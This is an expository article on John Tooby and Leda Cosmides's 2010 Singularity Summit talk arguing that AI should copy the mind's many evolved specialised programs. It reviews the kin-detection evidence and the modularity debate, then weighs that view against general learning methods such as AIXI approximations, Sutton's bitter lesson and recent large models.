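# John Tooby's 2010 Singularity Summit talk on the evolved mind and artificial intelligence

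## The talk, its audience and the surviving record

The American anthropologist John Tooby gave the talk "Can discovering the design principles governing natural intelligence unleash breakthroughs in artificial intelligence?" on 15 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a yearly conference on the future of technology. He wrote it with the psychologist Leda Cosmides. The audience was a mix of AI researchers, other scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists. According to the abstract, human intelligence comes from a large collection of specialised programs that natural selection built, and AI researchers should assemble a broad machine intelligence in the same way, piece by piece. Such a machine would also need accurate models of human motives to respect human values.

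### Tooby, Cosmides and evolutionary psychology

Tooby (1952–2023) spent most of his career at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he and Cosmides, his wife, founded and ran the Center for Evolutionary Psychology. Edge's *John Tooby (1952-2023)*, an obituary on the website that published many of his short essays, credits him with founding the field. In one of those essays, Tooby recalled that the hardest choice of his early scientific life was whether to give up quantum mechanics and cosmology to reverse engineer the "code" that natural selection had built into the human brain. One of his reasons for believing in 1970 that this could be done was the recent rise of computer science and cybernetics, so he was comparing minds with computers long before he addressed an audience of programmers.

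His record of lectures supports this. Tooby's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a session on cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence that he co-chaired at a conference in Ann Arbor in 1988. In 1990 he and Cosmides lectured on the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possibilities with each added choice until no person or computer can examine them all. They returned to the subject in Oxford in 1993 and at Davis in 1994. Tooby and Cosmides used this old difficulty in AI to argue that evolution would favour specialised mechanisms. That part of their case was about twenty years old by 2010, but their work on motives was more recent. At the time of the summit they were five years into a $2.5 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health, much of it for mapping how human motivation works.

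Evolutionary psychology tries to work out the design of the human mind using evolutionary biology and what is known of human prehistory. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby describe it as a way of thinking about psychology in general, not a subfield like the study of vision, so researchers on eyesight and jealousy can both practise it. They treat the mind as a set of information-processing procedures that run on the brain's circuits. To find out what a procedure does, they begin by asking what problem it solved for hunter-gatherers.

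An adaptive problem is one that recurred over many generations and whose solution affected reproduction. Telling kin from non-kin is an adaptive problem, because an ancestor who could not do it risked having children with a sibling. An evolved program is an information-processing mechanism in the brain that evolved by natural selection because it solved an adaptive problem. For example, a program for recognising siblings might take the sight of one's mother nursing a baby as input and produce the conclusion that the baby is a brother or sister.

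Tooby and Cosmides also use the word "module", by which they mean any mechanism organised to perform a particular function. It need not be isolated from the rest of the mind or located in one place in the brain. Some psychologists use the word more narrowly, for mechanisms that work in isolation from everything else a person knows. In Tooby and Cosmides' sense, the machinery of anger can count as a module even though an angry person draws on memory, language and the reading of faces.

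A general-purpose method, by contrast, is a way of reasoning or learning that applies to any subject. Logic is the plainest example, since "if A then B; A; therefore B" holds whether A is about chemistry or family. Everyone in the dispute accepts that such methods exist, but Tooby and Cosmides deny that a few of them could account for a human mind. They had made the same argument to physicists in May 1998, at the Institute for Theoretical Physics on their own campus. In the abstract of that talk, *Has Natural Selection Shaped How Humans Reason?*, they contrasted their view of the mind as "a network of dedicated computers", each running under its own peculiar logic, with the view that it is a blank slate with a few general principles.

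### The summit

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with machines more intelligent than people, hosted the 2010 summit. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the institute founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and the summit typically had about 25 speakers and drew more than 800 people over two days.

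The organisers took the word "singularity" from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Their press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), traces the term to a 1993 paper in which Vinge used it for the arrival of intelligence beyond the human level, which he expected to mean "a throwing away of all the previous rules". Better minds make better technology, which makes better minds, and each round of this feedback loop may come faster than the one before. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) reports that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, said everyone would either die at the hands of robots or live forever.

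Vinge had described two routes to this event. One is to build an artificial intelligence, and the other is to improve existing minds, which he called intelligence amplification. In the press release, Vassar announced intelligence amplification as the theme for 2010, along with neuroscience and bioscience. The programme therefore included Irene Pepperberg on the intelligence of parrots, Joe Tsien on the mice whose learning he had improved, and Allan Snyder on magnetic stimulation of the brain. Tooby is not among the eleven speakers named in the press release.

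Tooby does appear in a preview of the event by We Blog the World (2010), a culture and travel site. The first day was largely about the brain. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski thought that science was close to understanding it, and the biologist Dennis Bray thought science was far from it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning. The second day was mostly about medicine, the environment and the end of scarcity. Tooby spoke that day, and was to look at general intelligence "through the lens of understanding narrow evolved intelligences".

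His subject fitted that year's focus on natural minds better than that day's programme. It also differed from most of what the brain scientists had presented the day before. A researcher who wants to reverse-engineer the brain can start from neurons and try to copy what they do. Tooby and Cosmides instead ask first what a program had to compute to be useful to an ancestor, and then look for the wiring. This approach is attractive to an engineer because a description of what a program computes could in principle be implemented on a computer without simulating any neurons.

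Tooby's CV has three entries for the summit. The first lists the talk under his name and Cosmides's, but MIRI's archive lists only him, so the two of them probably wrote it and he delivered it. The second, for the same day, is a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence". Tooby sat on it with Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source project to build a general machine intelligence; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute; and Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, whose own talk at the summit was on universal measures of intelligence. The third is a "workshop on applications" on 16 August, the day after the summit closed. The CV gives only the workshop's title, which suggests that somebody at the institute wanted to know whether the ideas could be put to use.

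### How Tooby and Cosmides put the case to AI researchers

The abstract opens on the audience's own ground. Tooby and Cosmides remark that the goal of a generally intelligent machine "keeps retreating", and they offer the human mind, the only broad intelligence anyone knows of, as a "working prototype". This is a shrewd way to talk to engineers. An engineer who has failed for decades to build a device, and who then hears that a finished one is available for inspection, will want to take it apart. (Whether the device can only be built that way is another matter, and a prototype cannot settle it.)

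Most of this was not new. Tooby (2009), in *The Great Pivot*, had already written that the goal retreats like the horizon "as fast as it is approached". He wrote the piece in answer to Edge's annual question to its contributors, "What will change everything?", and began with the summit's subject, an artificial intelligence that would revise itself and grow at an accelerating rate. Tooby called this the most keenly awaited of all technological developments, but wrote that an all-purpose artificial intelligence would "remain elusive" for the foreseeable future. He blamed AI researchers' mistaken assumption that the best methods of thinking are the ones that work on any content. In his account, they had expected a dazzling intelligence to emerge once a computer had such methods, some facts and faster hardware, but none had.

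The line about the retreating goal suggests that Tooby still held that view in August 2010. If so, he was a sceptic at a conference of enthusiasts. He thought the field was taking the wrong approach, but he proposed an alternative, a network of many specialised intelligences.

### What survives of the talk

The talk is less well documented than the event. MIRI's archive has an audio file of it but no transcript. Only three of the archive's 21 items for 2010 have one, the talks by Hassabis, Vassar and Yudkowsky. A first batch of twelve video recordings, posted in 2010, included the panel but not the talk. A later index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, has both. In the comments under that index, volunteers divided up talks to transcribe, but nobody chose Tooby's, and no published transcript has come to light. Any account of the argument from written sources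 therefore relies on texts that Tooby and Cosmides wrote before or after the talk, plus one listener's notes.

The abstract is the best of these texts because it is short, deals only with this talk and sets out the whole argument in order. It comes second-hand, from the technology blogger Brian Wang's coverage of the summit, but it is almost certainly Tooby's own writing. It shares whole phrases and unusual details with the 2009 essay, including the geometry of parallax as a cue to depth, the baby nursed by one's mother as a cue to kinship, and the name "mosaic AI" for the network of specialised intelligences. The abstract is good evidence of what Tooby and Cosmides meant to argue. Its more serious weakness is that it is poor evidence of what the audience heard, since speakers write abstracts in advance and may then run out of time, drop sections or respond to the previous speaker.

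Wang, by contrast, was in the room, so his notes reflect the talk as delivered. But he wrote only a few lines, and he found the talk hard to follow. His notes can confirm that a subject came up, but they aren't enough to settle a dispute about what Tooby meant.

The reasoning behind the abstract has to be drawn from other writings. *The Great Pivot*, published the year before the talk, is the closest in wording, though it also covers subjects far from the talk's title, such as a proposal for game-like AI tutors that could teach someone physics in four months. In *The Iron Law of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) still recommended that anyone who wants human-like machines first understand the human-like intelligences that already exist. The scientific papers go far deeper than either essay and report the experiments. None of these writings records what Tooby said on 15 August 2010, but he and Cosmides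 repeated their main claims so consistently, from the conference papers of around 1990 to the 2015 essay, that it would be surprising if the talk had departed from them. Inferring the talk's details is riskier, because an argument that appears only in 2015 may be one that Tooby had not yet thought of in 2010.

There is little evidence of how the talk was received. Wang called it dense, and the review of the summit on Singularity Hub, a technology news site, did not mention it, though a reviewer with some twenty talks to cover has to leave most of them out. The extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Selection of Singularity Summit 2010 Coverage* (2010), a round-up from the following week, cover other topics, including Goertzel's work on long-lived fruit flies and Kurzweil's forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain within about two decades. The round-up also points to another report,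 a live blog of the whole weekend at a site called the Speculist.

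## Tooby's case that the human mind is made of specialised programs

Tooby's advice to AI researchers rested on his claim that human intelligence comes from many specialised programs. The abstract gives the argument for this in a compressed form. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, fill in most of the missing steps. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

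1. A general-purpose method has to work on every subject, so it can use only rules that hold for every subject.
2. Such rules exclude very few possibilities, so a mind that relied on them alone would face a combinatorial explosion and could not decide in time to act.
3. Many useful facts hold in one domain only, and some of them are facts that nobody could discover in a single lifetime.
4. Natural selection can build these facts into a program anyway, because designs that led to more surviving offspring spread whether or not any creature understood why they worked.
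5. A program with the right facts built in can solve its own problem faster, and from less evidence, than a general method can. Tooby and Cosmides call such programs "better than rational" within their domains.
6. Our ancestors faced many different problems, and success at one had little in common with success at another. Selection should therefore have produced many specialised programs.

To see how serious the combinatorial explosion is, suppose that a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each. That makes 10^20 possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to finish. If a shortcut left only two options worth considering at each step, the number of plans would fall to 2^20, or about a million, and the same computer would finish in about a thousandth of a second. Ermer and colleagues add that giving a general system a few constraints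 would not be enough, because a system can tolerate very few open choices before it becomes too slow to be useful.

The abstract gives three examples of facts that could serve as shortcuts. When a person's head moves, nearby things shift across the field of view more than distant ones do, and a visual program can use the geometry of this effect, called parallax, to work out depth. Objects are solid, so a program for reasoning about them can ignore any future in which one passes through another. And a baby your mother nurses is probably your sibling. Logic alone can't establish this, because the conclusion needs an extra premise about how mammals behave, but a specialised program can have that premise built in. Neither this premise nor the geometry of parallax is useful for the other's task.

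The combinatorial argument shows that a mind needs shortcuts, but a general learner might pick those up from experience. The case for specialised programs therefore depends heavily on facts that nobody could learn. Ermer and colleagues give the example of plant toxins that an adult's liver handles easily but that sometimes harm an embryo. A pregnant woman eats thousands of compounds, early miscarriages often go unnoticed, and people might blame a birth defect on anything from an injury to a curse. No individual could work out the connection, but over thousands of generations women who avoided the riskier foods had more healthy children. On this account, the nausea of early pregnancy comes from a temporary adjustment to the ordinary system of food aversion.

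They also argue that no single measure of success would work for every problem. The qualities someone looks for in a partner don't help them choose a meal or judge a brother. They compare an all-purpose mental program to "Stoppit", a spray in a Gary Larson cartoon that stops dripping taps, taxis, crying babies and charging elephants. This is a stronger argument about motives than about reasoning, because people can use logic to work out how to get what they want, but something else has to determine what they want.

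### How people recognise their siblings

According to Wang's notes, which also list a "sexual value estimator", the talk covered kin detection. Kin detection is a good test of the theory because the problem is clear and the predictions are unusually precise.

An ancestor who could recognise siblings benefited in two ways. Siblings share genes, so a gene that leads people to help their siblings can spread through the copies those siblings carry. It spreads when the benefit to the sibling, multiplied by the degree of relatedness (0.5 for full siblings), is greater than the loss to the helper. Recognising siblings also prevents inbreeding, which makes children more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene.

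But nobody can see relatedness, and a child could not learn by trial and error which signs of it to trust, because checking them would require already knowing who the relatives were. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, concluded that evolution must have specified the signs in advance. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, argue that asking adults would not reliably solve the problem, because kinship words are unreliable (an "aunt" may be an uncle's wife) and parents have interests of their own. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she gains if they treat one another equally, even when some are only half-siblings.

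Lieberman and colleagues proposed two cues for recognising siblings. The better one is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Only an older sibling can have seen this, so a younger one has to rely on the number of years the two lived together while growing up. In their model, a program combines the cues into a kinship index, an internal estimate of how closely another person is related to oneself. Two other programs, one for altruism and one for sexual attraction, then use the index. A high index makes a person more willing to help the sibling and more averse to sex with them.

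The researchers tested the model with surveys of more than 600 people, most of them around 20 years old. One group of 154 reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others ranked 19 acts, including sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were, or said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The researchers counted the newborn cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother.

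The table shows how strongly years of living together correlated with each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Sample | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 287 sibling pairs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 people | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling, rated (men only) | 246 sibling pairs | 0.24 | −0.18 |
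| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, ranked | 243 people | 0.33 | −0.10 |

When the newborn cue was present, altruism was high however long the siblings had shared a home. Without it, a person needed roughly 14 to 18 years with a sibling to reach the same level. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that something must combine the two cues before they affect altruism and sexual aversion, because the effects would add up if each cue acted directly, and they did not. They also thought the similar pattern in altruism and aversion suggests a single index behind both, since helping a brother and being disgusted by the thought of sex with him have little else in common.

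They also tested a more ordinary explanation, that stable or traditional families both keep siblings together for longer and teach strict views on incest. If so, years spent with a same-sex sibling should also have predicted moral opposition to incest, but they did not (the correlation was −0.01, among 30 people).

Among people who knew that an older sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer were more altruistic (0.38, in 22 pairs), and the men reported more disgust (0.47, in 16 pairs). The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the program runs on its own cues even when a person knows the sibling is not a biological one. Beliefs about relatedness also mattered. Among younger siblings in general, they predicted altruism better than years together did, once the researchers adjusted each for the other (0.29 against 0.12).

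A more serious weakness is that the table might partly reflect birth order, since nearly everyone without the newborn cue was a younger sibling and everyone with it was an older one. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at older siblings. Among them, the newborn cue predicted altruism (0.32, or 0.22 after adjusting for years together), while the effect of years together almost vanished after adjusting for the cue. But only about a fifth of these 128 pairs lacked the cue, and the younger child in them was almost always a stepsibling or a half-sibling on the father's side. Lieberman and colleagues concede in their supplement that they had too few such cases to draw reliable conclusions about them.

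### Later tests of the two cues

The findings on altruism have held up well. Sznycer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two samples from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village of about 600 people on the Caribbean island of Dominica. They asked the villagers, among other things, whether they would serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. The pattern was statistically significant in five samples and fell just short of significance in the Argentine one. Seeing one's father with the newborn made no detectable difference. These tests were not fully independent, since Lieberman was a co-author. One Californian sample also matches the 2007 altruism sample so closely in age that it probably includes many of the same people.

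A separate Finnish team, Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), found the same pattern in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*. They used a large population survey and compared siblings within the same family, which removes many differences between families. Adult siblings had more contact, felt closer and helped each other more if the newborn cue had been present. Where it had been absent, contact, closeness and help all rose with the number of years the siblings had lived together.

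The evidence on incest is more mixed. Much of the older work concerns unrelated children who grew up together, such as those on Israeli kibbutzim and Taiwanese girls whose future husbands' families adopted them in infancy. Such pairs married less often, or had fewer children when they did marry, as expected if the program had wrongly classed them as siblings. Critics have disputed this reading of the records. Sznycer and colleagues also describe a Belgian experiment that recorded young women's facial muscles while they imagined sex with a brother. Those who had lived longer with an older brother showed more disgust.

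Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report the clearest negative result in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, an online survey of 1,863 adults. About 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling. The newborn cue made no difference to the odds of such contact, even among older siblings, and it was unrelated to disgust. People who had lived closer to a sibling reported less sexual contact, but this effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

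The lost effect of proximity is only weak evidence against the theory, because the adjustments included disgust and sexual interest. If living together prevents incest by changing those feelings, adjusting for them would hide the effect. Much of the contact was also childhood play, beginning at about age ten. The failure of the newborn cue is harder to explain away, because it failed before any adjustment, although Babchishin and colleagues measured it differently from the 2007 study. The abstract of *Gender/Sex Preferences May Moderate the Relationship between Cohabitation and Sibling Incest* (2025) describes a survey of 1,623 adults that again linked longer cohabitation to less sexual interest in contact between hypothetical siblings. Years together therefore have fair support as a cue for both programs, but the newborn cue has good support only for altruism.

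### How much another person's welfare counts

In Tooby and Cosmides's theory, the kinship index helps to set another internal number, the welfare tradeoff ratio. This is the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own when the two conflict. If Anna's ratio towards Ben is 0.5, a gain of 75 units for him is worth 37.5 to her (0.5 × 75), so she will give up 30 units of her own welfare to provide it. She won't give up 30 for him to gain 50, which is worth only 25 to her.

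According to Sznycer and colleagues, evolutionary theory predicts that, other things being equal, a boy will value his full brother's welfare half as much as his own and his half-sister's a quarter as much. Their mother would prefer him to value everyone's welfare as much as his own, so the theory predicts quarrels over sharing even in affectionate families.

The ratio applies to friends and strangers as well as relatives. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, treat anger as a program for recalibrating such ratios. For example, if a friend lets Anna lose 50 to save himself 5, his choice implies that he weights her welfare at no more than a tenth of his own. In their account, Anna's anger is a way to make him give her welfare more weight.

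The proposal can be tested, because someone who relies on a single stored ratio should choose consistently. If Anna refuses to give up 30 so that Ben gains 50, she should also refuse to give up 6 so that he gains 10. The proposal goes well beyond the kin detection results, which show that altruism varies with certain cues but not that people's choices follow one number for each person they know.

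### The dispute over modules

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the word "module" famous in 1983, but he meant something narrower by it than Tooby and Cosmides do. His modules cannot use much of what a person knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after a person has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the result.

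Fodor thought perception and language worked like this but reasoning could not. He argued that almost anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe next, and that information from the eyes, the ears and memory has to come together somewhere. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) quotes him: "Mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't." On this view, a mind made wholly of modules would be impossible.

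Ermer and colleagues answer that Fodor's definition is eccentric. The word "module" came from AI, and they use it in its original, broader sense. The difference matters for kin detection. Knowing the truth did not stop the cue from working on adoptive siblings, just as it does not stop people from seeing the illusion. But beliefs about relatedness also affected altruism, so the system as a whole is not sealed off. It therefore might not qualify as a module on Fodor's strict definition, though it plainly does in Tooby and Cosmides's sense.

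This answers the complaint about the word better than it answers Fodor's underlying doubt. Anyone who thinks the mind consists of many interacting programs still has to explain how the programs' results combine when a person weighs a decision or solves a problem that no ancestor faced. Cosmides and Tooby have a separate theory of how people solve such new problems, which they call improvisational intelligence.

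Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the two sides have been talking past each other for decades. They distinguish three levels for describing a mind, using the example of a visit to the doctor. The patient complains of back pain. The doctor explains that a nerve whose function is to relay pain signals is misfiring, and prescribes a drug that acts on the swollen tissue around it. All three descriptions can be true at once. Fodor, they argue, was working at the patient's level, where there is a "you" who thinks and decides, and his modules are whatever lies outside that person's control. Evolutionary psychologists work at the level of functions, where there are only mechanisms with inputs and outputs, and no central "you". Pietraszewski and Wertz would drop the word "module" and have researchers state which level they mean.

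They also argue that, at the level of functions, the claim that the mind consists of evolved mechanisms (along with their by-products and some noise) follows directly from natural selection. Egeland objects that this overlooks real disagreements about evidence, and that Fodor himself seems to be writing about functions in a later book. Egeland is right that the argument leaves out something important, because a single flexible learning system would also be an evolved mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby say as much when they consider a general "expertise system" as a rival explanation of why people notice faces. Natural selection does not by itself settle how many mechanisms there are or how narrow each one is.

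### From one program to thousands

Cosmides and Tooby's *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* refers to "thousands of evolved circuits". Good evidence for one program, which recognises siblings, does little to show that there are thousands, or even hundreds. Sibling recognition may also be an unusually favourable case, because mistakes about kin were harmful, the best cues stayed the same for a very long time, and a child could not have learned them.

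There is evidence for other programs. In their 2013 review, Cosmides and Tooby describe an experiment in which people looked for the difference between two rapidly alternating photographs of a scene. Participants spotted changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to plants, buildings, tools or vehicles, even though modern city-dwellers have far more practice at watching cars than animals, and far more reason to. This is hard to explain if people simply learn from experience what to pay attention to.

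Ermer and colleagues argue for the larger number using what they call task analysis. A researcher takes a problem that our ancestors faced and works out what a program would need to solve it well. They report that most such problems require a lot of specialised machinery. They also reject the view that scientists should assume as few specialised programs as possible, because selection favours the design that performs better, which may not be the simplest. They accept that some fairly general programs exist, but think these are useful only in combination with specialised ones.

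Task analysis gives a good reason to look for specialised programs, but it is weaker evidence that they exist. It shows what a good solution would need, and evolution may have produced a poorer one or used the same learning mechanism for several problems.

The philosopher Subrena Smith doubts that even a long list of discoveries would be enough. In a passage that appears in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), she argues that researchers cannot show that the mechanisms behind present behaviour descend from mechanisms that produced the same behaviour in our ancestors. This objection has some force for behaviour peculiar to humans that leaves no trace in the archaeological record, but less for kin detection, because many other animals also recognise their kin. Belding's ground squirrels, for example, do so partly by growing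 up together. It would be odd if humans alone had lost this ability and then reinvented it by other means.

Despite his criticisms, Egeland credits evolutionary psychology with many hypotheses that later evidence supported. But each program needs its own evidence. Researchers have tested kin detection for nearly two decades and still disagree about whether one of its two cues affects sexual aversion. The figure of thousands of programs rests mainly on the theoretical argument.

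## What Tooby told AI researchers to build, and the case for general methods

Tooby concluded from his account of the mind that AI researchers should stop looking for one general algorithm and build a mosaic AI instead. They would write a specialised intelligence for one family of problems, then another for the next, and connect the two. The abstract of the 2010 talk allows for some general strategies as a supplement, but the machine would rely mainly on its specialised parts and become broadly intelligent only as researchers added more of them.

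The parts of the mosaic could come from several sources, only one of which was copying the human mind. In his 2009 essay, Tooby expected that duplicating the mind's programs would bring "a tremendous leap toward AI". He also counted successful scientific theories as specialised intelligences, since each is a set of principles for solving one family of problems, and a computer model can apply them as well as a community of scientists can. By 2015 he also thought engineers could invent programs that no animal has, because evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

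### The iron law of intelligence

In 2015 Tooby stated his objection to general algorithms as an "iron law of intelligence": "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby give an example from colour vision that fits the law. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although sunset light is much redder, because the visual system corrects for the ways natural light changes. The correction fails under the sodium lamps of a car park, where red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

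Tooby concluded that there can be no "master algorithm" for general intelligence, and that adding transistors will not produce one. He recommended bundling "idiot savants", his term for programs that are brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else. Each new program handles some problems the others can't, so the range of problems the bundle can't handle shrinks, though it never disappears.

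A bundle of programs creates its own engineering problems. The system needs a way to determine when each program, or combination of programs, will help more than it harms. Programs that store information in different forms need a common format or a translator. And when two programs would trigger opposite actions, one has to override the other. Tooby had faced this last problem halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to get somewhere safe.

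Tooby said natural selection solved these problems by testing the programs together, according to how well the whole bundle controlled an animal's behaviour. He did not explain how engineers might do the same. Doing it by hand would be daunting, since a thousand programs form almost 500,000 pairs, and the programs in any pair might conflict.

The iron law is plausible if it covers every possible problem, because an assumption that helps in one imaginable world will mislead in another. But an AI only has to handle the actual world, where many problems share some structure. We can't infer from the law how competent a single method can become there.

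### The panel on narrow and general intelligence

Two of the other panellists at the summit expected more from general methods than Tooby did. According to Wang's notes, Yudkowsky defended general intelligence as something humans have beyond what other primates have. The comparison supports his view, since chimpanzees must also have sophisticated programs for social life to form and break political alliances, yet only humans invented writing and spacecraft.

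Legg cited a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action with the highest average reward across all of them. No real computer could do this, so AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour that engineers can only approximate.

Legg probably had in mind the program that Veness, Ng and colleagues described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). A full search of possible futures would run into the combinatorial explosion, so their program samples futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It considers only prediction rules that look for patterns in recent observations, and it still favours the simpler ones.

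The same algorithm learned to navigate small mazes, beat a predictable opponent at rock-paper-scissors, and play noughts and crosses and a form of poker with three cards, all without knowing the rules at the start. It came close to the best possible play on eight such problems, but it learned slowly. Noughts and crosses took 500,000 turns against an opponent that moved at random, and the poker took 5 million.

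The experiment exposes a weak step in Tooby's argument from combinatorial explosion. Sampling promising futures and preferring simple explanations, two rules that apply to any subject, were enough to make these problems manageable. Tooby could reasonably have been unimpressed, since a child learns noughts and crosses in an afternoon, and in 2010 nobody could be sure whether the same rules would be enough for problems of realistic size.

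### Common ground

Wang also noted that Tooby agreed with much of what Yudkowsky said, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier writing. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky started from Tooby and Cosmides's account of evolution. He criticised "physics envy" in AI, the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence as a single equation explains many physical phenomena. He expected a mind to need many specialised subsystems that depend on one another.

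Yudkowsky differed from Tooby on what some of the subsystems are for. Tooby's programs each deal with a part of the world, such as kin or predators, while Yudkowsky gave more attention to subsystems that do an internal job for the whole mind. He compared them to the heart, which helps an animal run down prey by supplying oxygen to its entire body.

He also thought engineers could reverse the order in which evolution worked. Evolution cannot plan, so it had to accumulate complex abilities that were each immediately useful, and general intelligence came last. A designer could begin with a crude but complete general mind and improve it, partly by using whatever intelligence the mind already had. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

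Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. They call this ability improvisational intelligence and contrast it with the "dedicated intelligence" of a program that solves one ancestral problem. Their example of improvisation is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle species. No program for finding beetle poison could have spread through the human species, because most of our ancestors never encountered the beetle.

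The ability to improvise is a puzzle for Cosmides and Tooby's theory, because natural selection can build a mechanism only around conditions that recurred for many generations, and improvisation exploits conditions that did not. They suggest that a mind with many specialised programs can treat a new situation as a new combination of familiar elements. It can see the same man as a physical object, an animal, somebody's son or a being with beliefs, and each description allows different inferences. They think general reasoning rules can also work well in such a mind, because the specialised programs limit the possibilities.

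Improvisation also requires a person to keep track of where a piece of information holds. The mushrooms here may be edible while those three miles away are poisonous. Cosmides and Tooby therefore proposed a "scope syntax", a system of mental labels that limits how far each belief can spread. These labels let a parent imagine a toddler grabbing a knife from the counter, and move the knife, without remembering the accident as real. They suspected that nobody yet had a full account of how improvisation evolved or what it needs to work.

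Both sides accepted that people have broad intelligence and that a mind has specialised parts. They disagreed about how much a general method could achieve without many specialised programs already in place.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, later made a much stronger case against building in specialised knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves for a while and then stalls. A rival approach then overtakes it by using far more computation for search and learning.

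He gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that included knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and cylinders.

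Sutton and Tooby both thought that the contents of minds are enormously complicated and that no simple formula will capture them. Tooby took this as a reason to map the contents piece by piece. Sutton thought their complexity was endless, so researchers should build only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

Evolutionary psychologists can partly answer Sutton. He objects to building in "how we think we think", but they distrust introspection too and run experiments instead. Their description of the mental program for recognising siblings came from that research, and few people would have guessed its details through introspection. Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions. One is convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, on the assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle.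 Such assumptions resemble the built-in shortcuts that Tooby admired, but they are very few compared with the hundreds or thousands of programs he had in mind.

### Broad competence from general methods

Tooby's boldest claim was that general methods would not produce broad competence, and the evidence since 2010 counts against it. Companies now train their leading models with a general method that works for subjects as different as chemistry and law. Training first adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts text well. The network then practises on problems, and training adjusts the numbers again according to the results.

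OpenAI reported that one such model, GPT-6 Astra, set new records on a range of mathematics and science evaluations. The model can operate professional software to inspect data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for an earlier OpenAI model.

Biology looked like a harder case because AI had progressed more slowly there than in mathematics or physics. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes the slower progress to biology's dependence on laboratory experiments. Protein design in particular relied on specialised models. OpenAI itself had trained a separate model, GPT-4b micro, on protein data enriched with evolutionary and functional information.

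OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 attached to their targets, including at least one for each target.

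A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this result with the 19% that the makers of the specialised model RFdiffusion originally reported. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives further comparisons. Only the first row of the table comes from laboratory tests, and its two figures come from separate experiments, so they can be compared only roughly.

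| Task | General model's success rate | Specialised model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attach to a target | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins built around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (OpenAI's internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Proteins with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

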